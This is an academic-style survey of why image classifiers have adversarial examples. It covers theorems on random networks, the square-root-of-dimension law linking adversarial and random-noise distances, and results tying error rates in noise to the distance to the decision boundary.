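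Suppose a linear score has a weight vector w whose d entries are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the image is scaled to an L2 length of √d, or 28 for an MNIST digit. The score then has a typical size of about 1. Its gradient is w, whose length is also close to 1. Dividing the score by the length of w gives the distance to the boundary, which is about 1, or one twenty-eighth of the image's length for MNIST. A random perturbation of length r shifts the score by only about r/√d, so it must be about as long as the image to shift the score by 1.

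The output is small because the image's direction is arbitrary relative to the random weights, so most of its effect cancels. The effects of a perturbation along the gradient all add up, so it needs only about 1/√d of the image's length to affect the output as much as the whole image does.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, carried this over to a network with one hidden layer of k units:

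f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)]

Each a is +1 or −1 at random, each w is a random weight vector of length about 1, and ψ is the activation function, which makes the network nonlinear. The sign of f(x) is the answer. Three facts give the result:

- The output is of order 1, since it is a sum of k terms with random signs divided by √k.
- The gradient also has a length of order 1. It is a similar sum of the weight vectors, each multiplied by the slope of ψ at that unit.
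- The gradient hardly changes over short distances. For a smooth ψ, moving by one unit alters it by only about 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors.

One step of constant length against the gradient therefore changes the sign of the function's output. The function may be very complicated over distances comparable to √d, but it is almost linear over much shorter ones.

The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, needs a more careful proof because its slope jumps at zero. The argument still works because a short step switches few units on or off. At d = 784, a step of length 1 at right angles to the image and chosen independently of the weights switches about 1 per cent of them on average. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues could also have used one fixed direction for all inputs, which matches the "universal" perturbations others had found in trained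 networks.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, had already proved such a theorem for networks of any fixed depth, but only if each layer was much narrower than the one before. Their proof shows that the gradient stays large throughout a small region around the input, so an attacker who follows it downhill soon reaches the decision boundary. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, replaced the requirement that layers shrink with a much milder condition on width. They also showed that the result fails if the depth grows fast enough with d, because a random ReLU network then computes nearly the same output for every input and no small perturbation can change its answer.

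These results did not cover extremely wide networks, which left open the odd possibility that exponential width makes a network robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, ruled that out. Their proof only requires the network to be almost linear along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

A proof for convolutional networks took longer because they reuse the same weights across the image and so have much less independent randomness. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, Daniely (2025) used the fact that if the first layer's weights are random and favour no direction, rotating the input leaves the network's statistical behaviour unchanged. For odd activation functions, where ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), the network classifies half the rotated versions of an input as positive and the other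 half as negative. In high dimensions, nearly every point in the space of rotations is close to any set that fills half of that space, so nearly every input has a close neighbour with the opposite classification. The proof doesn't give a way to find that neighbour.

The distance is also weaker than it looks, because d in Daniely's theorem is the number of values at each position of the input, not the total number of values. A colour photograph has three values per position, far too few for the bound to be informative. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, obtained a distance based on the total dimension and showed that a single gradient step finds the perturbation with a probability of at least 0.95. They had to limit the depth and widths and exclude ReLU, although they allow smooth versions of it. In every layer, including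 the input, the number of values per position must also grow at least logarithmically with the number of positions, a condition that three colours may not meet.

The table uses d for the total input dimension and ‖x‖ for the length of the input.

| Result | Random networks covered | Perturbation length | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth, each layer much narrower than the last | ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors | Many small gradient steps |
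| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, width less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat greater than d | A constant times ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth, no layer exponentially wider than another | ‖x‖/√d times a constant that grows with depth | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, any large width, nearly any activation function | For two layers, ‖x‖/√d times a factor that may grow as slowly as one likes | One gradient step |
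| Daniely | Convolutional; any depth for odd activations, fixed depth for ReLU | At most about ‖x‖ divided by the root of the values per position | None given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth, limited widths, smooth activations | A constant times ‖x‖/√d, if most input values are not close to zero | One gradient step |

### How much carries over to trained networks

None of these theorems covers a network after ordinary training, because its weights are no longer random. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) covers a special case, lazy training, in which the network is so wide that it can fit its data while each unit's weights barely move. Theorists favour this regime because they can analyse it. The paper proves that, for a given input x, one gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d changes the answer for every setting of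 the weights within that small range of the starting point, so the result also applies to adversarial training that stays within the range. If all inputs have the same length, an attacker allowed a slightly larger perturbation succeeds on at least 90 per cent of them, whatever their distribution.

The theorem is about very high dimensions. It requires a width of at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If the unstated constant is 1, the minimum width for an MNIST digit is about 8.8 million and the maximum is 141, so no network qualifies until d reaches about 3 million. The paper's experiments are better evidence for images of ordinary size. Accuracy dropped sharply at perturbations of about the predicted length, and robust accuracy rose when the weights were allowed to move further from their starting values. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different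 Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) likewise traces part of the fragility of lazy training to badly scaled random starting weights. Some of the weakness in these models therefore comes from the weights they started with.

The evidence is less complete for networks whose weights change freely during training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, with every image scaled to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation only a few units long. The theory for random weights predicts perturbations of that size, but the match does not establish that the cause is the same. Montanari and Wu cite a proof by other researchers that two-layer ReLU networks are fragile after training has fitted every example, but the proof applies only when the number of training examples is at most about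 √d, which would be 28 digits for MNIST.

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks keep the near-linear behaviour of random ones. Even if they do, they aren't necessarily fragile. Bartlett and colleagues point to a training method by Qin, Martens and colleagues that keeps a network almost linear around each image and still makes it resist adversarial perturbations. Such a network is closer to Tanay and Griffin's example of black and white half-images, where the response is linear and the boundary is far from the images.

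## The square root of the dimension, 2015 to 2018

Theory can predict how close the decision boundary lies to an input when a network's weights are random, but researchers have to measure that distance in a trained network. The more useful theory starts from this distance, which is the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation, and predicts how much longer random noise must be to reach the same boundary. If the boundary is flat, the noise must be about √d times as long, where d is the input dimension. Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in 2015. In 2016, Fawzi and a partly different team extended the result to curved boundaries and tested it on trained networks.

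### A random direction and a flat boundary

Suppose that the boundary near an image is a hyperplane at distance r, and let n be the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. The shortest adversarial perturbation runs along n and has length r. A perturbation of length t in some other direction u brings the image closer to the boundary by only t(u·n), so it crosses when

t(u·n) ≥ r

For a random u, u·n is small. The squares of the d components of u add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. The square of the component along n also averages 1/d, so that component has a typical size of 1/√d, or 1/28 for an MNIST digit. Nearly all of a random perturbation moves the image parallel to the boundary, which has no effect on the label. To move the image a distance r along n, the perturbation has to be about 28 times as long as r.

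In high dimensions, u·n follows a normal distribution almost exactly, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. Half of all random directions point away from the boundary and never reach it, however long the perturbation. The 2016 definition of robustness to random noise avoids this difficulty by allowing both signs: it takes a random line through the image and records the nearer crossing on either side. The length needed is then r/|u·n|. The absolute value of a standard normal variable has a median of about 0.674, so

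median length = r√d / 0.674 ≈ 1.48 r√d

This comes to about 42 times r for MNIST, 82 times for CIFAR-10 and 575 times for ImageNet. The average length is not a useful summary because it is infinite, since a few random lines run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only at enormous distances.

### How often noise of a given length crosses

A related calculation gives the chance that a single draw of noise changes the label. Take Gaussian noise whose typical length is k times r, which means a standard deviation per pixel of σ = kr/√d. Its component along n is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, and the noise crosses the boundary if that component exceeds r:

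chance of crossing = Φ(−r/σ) = Φ(−√d/k)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Noise length | MNIST (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times r | 0.26% | 1.5 in 100 million | below 1 in 10³⁰⁰ |
| 20 times r | 8% | 0.28% | below 1 in 10⁸⁰ |
| 50 times r | 29% | 13% | about 4 in 10¹⁵ |
| 100 times r | 39% | 29% | about 5 in 100,000 |

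Random noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation changes the label of a digit about once in 400 draws. At the same multiple, noise almost never changes the label of a small colour photograph, and for an ImageNet photograph the chance is too small ever to observe. The chance approaches 50 per cent as the noise grows but cannot exceed it, because half of the draws move the image away from the decision boundary.

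The formula underestimates the error rate in the 2013 figure. For noise 16 times as long as r, it gives a crossing chance of about 4 per cent, but the classifier misread 49 per cent of the noisy digits. Schott and colleagues later measured a factor of about five on MNIST, which is also too small for a flat boundary, since noise five times as long as r should cross only about once in 100 million draws. Several assumptions may fail for digits. There are nine wrong classes, not one, and some digits lie much closer to a boundary than the average digit does. Noise on this scale may also move the image well beyond the region where the boundary is flat. Finally, if software clips the pixels to the range from 0 to 1, noise can only brighten a black background, which is a systematic shift that the formula doesn't cover.

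### Linear and quadratic classifiers

The 2015 paper measures robustness to noise with the growing sphere described earlier, where ε is the share of the sphere's surface allowed across the boundary. For a linear classifier and ε = 1 per cent, the paper's theorem puts the sphere's final radius between 0.31 and 1.07 times r√d. The normal approximation gives a more precise figure. One per cent of the sphere lies across the boundary when √d/k is 2.33, so the radius should be r√d/2.33, which is 12.0 times r for MNIST and 23.8 times r for CIFAR-10.

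Fawzi and colleagues measured both distances for support vector machines on two tasks, telling handwritten 4s from 5s and telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to a length of 1 and estimated the noise radius from 500 random draws at a time. The last column below is the ratio of the two averages.

| Task and classifier | Test error | Adversarial distance | Noise radius | Ratio |
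|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12.1 |
| Digits, quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11.3 |
| Digits, cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10.5 |
| Photographs, linear | 21.3% | 0.04 | 0.94 | 23.5 |
| Photographs, quadratic | 15.3% | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24.3 |
| Photographs, cubic | 15.0% | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22.3 |

The linear classifiers have exactly flat boundaries, so their ratios of 12.1 and 23.5 only confirm the arithmetic. The quadratic and cubic classifiers have curved boundaries and still come within about 13 per cent of the flat prediction. (The adversarial distances for the photographs have a single significant figure, so those ratios are rough.)

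The paper also tries to explain why r is small, which the √d law does not do. It starts from a toy problem in which each square image contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel of the first class is also brighter by a tiny amount a, and every pixel of the second class is darker by the same amount. A linear classifier cannot detect the line's orientation, but it can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixels. The distance to its boundary is a√d, which approaches zero as a does. For images of four pixels, a quadratic classifier can detect the orientation by multiplying neighbouring pixels. It also makes no errors, and its average distance to the boundary is 0.71 whatever the value of a.

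A general bound for linear classifiers has the same logic. If the two classes are equally common and the boundary passes through the origin, then

average distance ≤ half the distance between the class averages + 2M × error rate

where M is the greatest length an image can have. An accurate linear classifier therefore cannot be robust when the average images of the two classes look alike. Half the distance between the averages was 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs. By comparison, the typical image lay 0.72 and 0.39 away from the nearest image of the other class. For quadratic classifiers, the corresponding limit depends on how pairs of pixels vary together. It came to 1.4 and 0.87, more than the distance between the classes, so it rules out nothing of interest.

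Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers are fragile when they are too inflexible for their task. The results on digits support this, since the adversarial distance tripled from the linear to the cubic classifier. On photographs, however, the quadratic and cubic classifiers were no more robust than the linear one. Fawzi and colleagues suggested that better training might bring the more flexible classifiers closer to their theoretical limit. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017), a later review, describes the link between a deep network's flexibility and its robustness as an open problem.

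### Searching inside a random subspace

The 2016 paper uses the term semi-random noise for cases between random noise and adversarial search. The attacker looks for the shortest successful perturbation within a subspace spanned by m randomly chosen directions. With m = 1 this is random noise with both signs allowed, and with m = d it is an ordinary adversarial attack.

For a flat boundary, the attacker's best move is to follow the part of n that lies inside the subspace. The squared length of n is 1, and on average a random subspace captures a share m/d of it. The captured part therefore has a length of about √(m/d), and the shortest successful perturbation in the subspace has a length of about

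r√(d/m)

The captured share varies a lot between subspaces when m is small, but barely varies when m is larger. By the theorem in the 2016 paper, with ten classes and m = 250, the required length is between 0.85 and 1.22 times r√(d/m) with a probability of at least 97.8 per cent.

Partial control is so effective because of the square root. An attacker limited to 1 per cent of the dimensions captures 1 per cent of the squared length of n, and therefore a tenth of its length, so the perturbation needs to be only ten times as long as the minimum. For an ImageNet photograph, 1 per cent is about 1,505 directions. If the attacker instead tried that many random directions one at a time, the perturbation along the best one would typically have to be about 115 times as long as r. Combining the directions works better because each contributes a small push towards the boundary, and the attacker can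 choose the signs and sizes so that the pushes add up.

The 2015 paper found that for VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, the average adversarial perturbation had about 0.3 per cent of the length of the image. By the √(d/m) law, a perturbation confined to 1 per cent of the dimensions would need about 3 per cent of the image's length, and one along a single random direction would typically need more than the image's full length.

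Fawzi and colleagues illustrated the range with three perturbations that each made a network label a photograph of a cauliflower as an artichoke. The random noise was plainly visible, but a perturbation from a subspace of only ten dimensions was much less visible. They also built a subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes, with about one dimension for every 228 in the image. A combination of these words, too faint to notice, made the network label the image "pineapple". This subspace is not random, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it.

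Attacks without access to a network's gradients benefit from the same effect. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites one such attack, SimBA, which changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen pixel values out of roughly 150,000 and succeeded more than 98.6 per cent of the time.

### How flat the boundary has to be

A trained network's boundary curves, so the calculation works only if the boundary stays close to a plane over the ground that the perturbation covers. Most of that ground is sideways. Inside an m-dimensional subspace the image travels about r√(d/m) in total, but only r of this is towards the boundary. A surface with radius of curvature R bends away from its tangent plane by about s²/2R at a sideways distance s. With s = r√(d/m), the bend is

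r²d / (2mR)

and it is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rd/2m.

The condition in the 2016 paper has the same form. At each point of the boundary between two classes, it considers the largest ball that touches the boundary there and otherwise stays on one side, and takes the smaller of the two balls from the two sides. The smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary sets the curvature κ, which is 1 divided by that radius. A plane admits balls of any size, so its curvature is zero. The law holds approximately if

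κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d)

where ζ is a constant that depends on m and on the accepted probability of failure. For m in the hundreds, ζ is not much above 1. A search in 1 per cent of the dimensions then requires the boundary to have a radius of at least about 500 times r everywhere, and the bend at that radius is only about a tenth of r. When the condition holds, the shortest perturbation in the subspace has a length between 0.875 and 1.45 times r√(d/m), apart from further constants that are also close to 1 for large m.

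The guarantee for purely random noise requires a much flatter boundary than the one for semi-random noise, because purely random noise travels much farther sideways. With m = 1, the radius must be at least 5dζ times r. For an MNIST digit that is 3,920ζ times r, and ζ exceeds 1,000 in this case if the theorem's failure parameter is 0.05. A boundary that fails this condition can still follow the law, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

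The proof places the boundary between two balls that touch it at the point nearest the image, one on the image's side and one on the far side. A perturbation that stays inside the near ball cannot have crossed the boundary, which gives a lower limit on the length needed to cross. One that enters the far ball must have crossed, which gives an upper limit. In a two-dimensional slice through the image and the centre of a ball, the ball becomes a circle and the tangent plane a straight line. If θ is the angle between the perturbation and the direction n, the distances to the circle and to the line differ by a fraction of at most 2.25 × rκ × tan²θ. Since tan²θ is at most about d/m for a typical subspace, the curvature condition keeps this fraction small, and the result for flat boundaries carries over to curved ones.

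The condition applies separately to the boundary between each pair of classes. No curvature limit could hold for the full decision boundary, which has sharp corners wherever three classes meet, even for a linear classifier. The condition does not apply to classes whose boundaries are too far away for the perturbation to reach first.

### Four trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four convolutional networks. For each of 1,000 random images per network, they used a method similar to DeepFool to find the shortest perturbation they could, both in any direction and within a random subspace. They divided the length of the subspace perturbation by that of the unrestricted one, then divided the result by the predicted √(d/m), so a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

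| Network and data | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/36 | m = d/64 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The averages are all within 10 per cent of the prediction, across networks of very different sizes and images with 784 to 150,528 dimensions. Individual results vary more. At m = d/100, the standard deviation was 0.34 for the MNIST network, whose subspaces had only about eight dimensions, and 0.06 to 0.08 for the ImageNet networks. With eight-dimensional subspaces, even a flat boundary would give an average of about 1.1, because subspaces poorly aligned with the shortest direction to the boundary raise the average more than well-aligned ones lower it.

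Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, confirmed the law in a different way. They ran PGD inside random subspaces with a fixed limit on L2 length and recorded how often it succeeded. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. The curve of success rate against allowed length differed for each subspace size, but multiplying the length by √(m/d) made the curves almost coincide. The law therefore describes the spread of distances among images as well as the average.

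These results suggest that the boundaries between pairs of classes are nearly flat on the scale of the perturbations tested, up to about ten times r. The theorem derives the law from flatness, so the agreement is good evidence of flatness but not proof. Fawzi and colleagues could not calculate κ for a deep network because it depends on the most sharply curved point of the entire boundary. Instead, they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary and found it nearly straight except where it met a third class. The curvature in one set of slices was low enough to satisfy their condition for m of around d/1,000, though a slice can miss bends in other directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) provided more direct evidence in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, where they found that the boundary near data points was flat along most directions.

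A nearly flat boundary is hard to reconcile with the conjecture that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets. The errors fill the whole region on the far side of such a boundary, at least out to the distances tested. Random noise misses them because only a small component of it points towards them, not because they are rare in every direction.

Like the cancellation argument, the law does not explain why the boundary is close to the image. It gives only the ratio of two distances, so it would still hold if both doubled. The 2016 paper presents the result as a "blessing of dimensionality", because a high dimension lets a classifier withstand random noise even when its images lie very near a boundary.

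### Other kinds of noise

The √d in these results assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction. Noise in real images may affect only a few pixels or vary in strength from place to place. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) works out the ratio for a wide family of such disturbances. It measures robustness to noise as the smallest scale at which a share ε of the draws changes the label.

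For noise that moves each pixel by a random amount up to some maximum, the ratio of the noise's limit to the smallest adversarial maximum pixel change depends on the weights of the linear classifier. Apart from constants, it is

(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) / √(w₁² + … + w_d²)

This is the same as the ratio between adversarial and random shifts in the linear explanation, and it is proportional to √d for weight vectors in random directions.

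For Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, the ratio depends on how much of the noise falls along the classifier's weight vector. If most of it does, noise is nearly as effective as an attack. For a typical weight vector, the ratio is again about √d if the total amount of noise is the same, even when all of it is on a small group of pixels.

Franceschi and colleagues also replaced the curvature condition with a simpler one. Near the image, the boundary only has to lie between two parallel planes, one slightly in front of the nearest boundary point and one slightly behind it. If each plane is a fraction γ of r from that point, the bounds on the ratio loosen by factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ. This version applies to ReLU networks, whose boundaries have kinks, so the tangent balls used in the earlier proof do not exist at every point.

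They tested the predictions with ε = 1.5 per cent, first on a linear classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 and then on VGG-19 with 200 ImageNet photographs. The formula contains one constant, which they fitted on the digits and reused unchanged for VGG-19. It closely predicted the noise tolerance of both classifiers for every noise shape they tried. These experiments test random noise more directly than the four-network experiment, in which the attacker always had several dimensions to search.

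The formula also predicts how coarsely one can round an image's pixel values before a network changes its answer, if the rounding errors behave like random noise. Most of the 8,000 ImageNet photographs tested kept their label under heavy rounding, for example to three bits. Such rounding visibly distorts the picture, but its errors do not particularly tend to point towards the boundary.

The fit was worse when the noise depended on the image's content. Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same total amount of noise in each. For ε = 15 per cent, they predicted a ratio between √d/2 and 2√d. Most results fell in or near that range, but in images with large white areas VGG-19 tolerated more noise than the predicted upper limit. They suggest that this is because white pixels often belong to the background, so the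 direction towards the boundary is not random with respect to them.

The advantage of searching also depends on how one measures the size of the perturbation. Godfrey and colleagues repeated their subspace experiment with a limit on the maximum pixel change, letting the attacker alter only a random subset of the pixel values. The success rate then depended on ε × m/d, with no square root. Each pixel can contribute only a fixed amount to the shift under this limit, so an attacker with 1 per cent of the pixels gets about 1 per cent of the total shift and needs a maximum change 100 times as large to make up the difference. Under a limit on L2 length, the same attacker needs only ten times the length, because it can concentrate the entire length on the pixels it can alter.

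## What errors in noise say about the nearest adversarial example

The √d law uses an image's distance to the decision boundary to predict how much random noise the image can withstand. In 2019 Ford and colleagues reversed this reasoning. Networks occasionally misclassify noisy images, and if the boundary is flat, the frequency of those errors determines the distance to the nearest error. The question is then whether adversarial examples are closer than the error rate in noise implies, rather than why they exist when noise does so little harm. For most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images that Ford and colleagues tested, adversarial examples were no closer than that rate implied.

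### From an error rate to a distance

For an image at distance r from a flat boundary, the chance that Gaussian noise crosses the boundary is Φ(−r/σ), as in the calculation for noise of a given length. If μ is the error rate in noise, then μ = Φ(−r/σ), and solving for r gives the formula that Ford and colleagues used:

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is negative for any probability below one half, so r is positive.

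In their example, a classifier misreads 1 per cent of the noisy versions of an image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noisy versions lie about 5.54 away, 24 times as far. The dimension affects the length of the noise but does not appear in the formula for the distance to the nearest error. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, and the nearest error would be farther away than most of the noisy versions.

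| Error rate in noise | Distance to a flat boundary | Distance at σ = 0.1 | Noise length divided by distance (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 0.60 | 9 |

The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate in noise falls. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only about doubles the distance. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.6 has a length of about 233 and leaves photographs badly degraded. A classifier with a flat boundary could misclassify only about 4 in 10¹⁷ of these noisy images if its nearest error were even 5 units away, and that rate is too low for any test to measure.

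### Tests on five networks

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally, one with noise and one adversarially, and on two ImageNet networks, one trained normally and one with noise. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the decision boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ from the image.

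Most images fell close to this line. But the search covered only perturbations up to length 1, so the comparison cannot test the formula for images whose σ was above about 0.43. The distances are also upper estimates, because a search can miss the nearest adversarial example.

Noise training and adversarial training both raised the tolerated σ and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had the larger effect on σ and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network fell farthest from the line, with errors farther away than its performance in noise predicted. That makes sense, since adversarial training targets the most harmful directions.

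In one ImageNet example, noise was added to a photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, where the noise has a length of about 31, the network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 from the original, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an image only 0.024 away that the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38 per cent of the noisy copies would have crossed it. Either the network labelled a large share of them "indri" (the paper does not give the figure), or the boundary bends sharply there.

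Another experiment shows that the harmful direction is already present in the noise. For one CIFAR-10 image, about 1.7 per cent of noisy copies were errors at σ = 0.05, which implies an error at a distance of about 0.11 from the clean image. PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues then averaged many of the noisy copies that the network misclassified. Each was about 2.8 from the clean image, but their average was only 0.33 away and was still an error. Averaging cancels the parts of the noise parallel to the boundary, which differ from draw to draw, and keeps the small shift towards the boundary that the errors share.

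Plots of two-dimensional slices through image space are mostly consistent with this explanation. In several, the error from noise and the error from PGD lie in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. In others, the two errors have different wrong labels, and in one slice through two noise errors, the boundary does not come near the clean image.

Errors in noise affect many images, not just a few difficult ones. Even after training on noise with σ = 0.1, a network misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies of about 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images. By the formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of about 0.31.

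### The 2013 digits again

The formula does badly on the 2013 digits, where it predicts about 4 per cent errors at σ = 1 instead of 49. Under the formula, 49 per cent errors would put the boundary only 0.025 away. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples at about 1.76, some 70 times farther, so the nearest errors were surprisingly far away given the error rate in noise.

Counting all nine wrong labels explains more of the errors, but not all of them. If all nine boundaries were flat and none was closer than 1.76, the error rate could not exceed nine times 3.9 per cent, or 35 per cent. Under these assumptions the rate would be lower than that limit, because most of the boundaries are presumably farther away than the nearest one.

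The search may also have overestimated the distances. With a single boundary, it would have to be wrong by a factor of 70 to explain the errors in noise, which is not credible because DeepFool later found very similar distances. With nine boundaries in perpendicular directions, a much smaller mistake would be enough. If all nine were at 1.46 instead of 1.76, noise would cause 49 per cent errors, but real digits are unlikely to be equally close to all nine classes.

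Variation in the digits' distances from the boundary also raises the error rate, because moving some digits closer adds more errors than moving others the same amount farther away removes. If half the digits were 0.5 from a flat boundary and half were 3.02 from it, the average distance would still be 1.76, but the error rate would be about 15 per cent.

The two networks with hidden layers had error rates of 5 per cent at σ = 0.3, which suggests this kind of variation. For a digit 1.7 from a flat boundary, about the average for these networks, the predicted rate is below one in 100 million, and multiplying it by nine still leaves it far below 5 per cent. A minority of digits much closer to the boundary would account for the errors.

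Curvature matters at σ = 1 because the noise moves the image so far sideways. Over a sideways distance of 28, a boundary that curves towards the image with a radius of about 220 comes 1.76 closer. If it curved this way in every direction, about half of all noisy digits would cross it. Over the length of the adversarial perturbation, the same boundary bends by less than 0.01 and would look flat. At σ = 0.3 it would come only about 0.16 closer, so this amount of curvature could not explain the errors there.

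Clipping could also have a large effect. At σ = 1 it would brighten black pixels and darken white ones by 0.32 on average. On a purely black-and-white digit, these average changes add up to a shift of length 8.8, which is five times as long as the adversarial perturbation and the same in every draw of the noise.

The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these causes, especially as the classifier that scored 51 per cent is unnamed. The formula is better suited to noise faint enough that errors are rare, and Ford and colleagues tested it on noise of that kind.

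### A bound that needs no flat boundary

The same expression appears in a theorem that makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a relative of the old result that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest possible fence. Here, probability under Gaussian noise takes the place of area. Let E be any set into which the noise falls with probability μ, and let E grow by adding every point within a distance t of it. Then

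chance of landing within t of E ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ)

A half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, gives exact equality. Any other set with the same probability grows at least as fast. If E is the error set and μ is below a half, setting the right-hand side to a half gives

median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

So if a network misclassifies 1 per cent of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of those copies are within 0.23 of an input it misclassifies. No design or training method can avoid this without lowering the error rate.

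The theorem applies to typical noisy images and guarantees nothing about the clean one. Suppose a classifier correctly labels everything within a distance of 5.71 from a certain CIFAR-10 image and mislabels everything farther away. At σ = 0.1, it would misclassify about 1 per cent of noisy copies, because the length of the noise varies slightly around 5.54. A typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be 5.71 from one. The link between errors in noise and adversarial examples of clean images therefore depends on the measurements, which suggest that real error sets are more like half-spaces than like the region outside a sphere.

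The link between errors in noise and the nearest adversarial example does not always hold in practice. A digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially resists small changes to every pixel, yet in noise with σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to threshold its input, which removes small changes but does not help with large ones. Thresholding suits MNIST because nearly all of its pixels are black or white.

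They also compared their five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with the theorem's limit, running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The median distances to the errors it found were already close to the maximum that the error rates allow. Changing the shape of the error sets around noisy images could therefore increase these distances only slightly unless the error rates also fell, and adversarial training increased them mainly by reducing errors in noise. Randomized smoothing, which labels an image by a vote over noisy copies, uses a similar formula to guarantee a minimum distance.

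### Theorems about every classifier

In 2018 several groups applied this kind of geometry to the images themselves, to ask whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples. They relied on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set that holds half the probability.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point is on. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a PGD search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Below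 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

Their theorem limits the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. The limit is roughly

−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d

where μ is now the error rate on ordinary points of the sphere. This is the earlier formula with σ = 1/√d, the standard deviation of one coordinate of a random point on the sphere. An error rate of 1 per cent in 500 dimensions puts the average point within about 0.10 of an error. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to the limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure.

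The theorem does not imply that a classifier must make errors. One of the three designs could represent the correct boundary exactly, and with unlimited training data it learned that boundary and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, it still made no errors in 20 million tests, but more than half of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were outside the correct range. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that should classify points on the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data.

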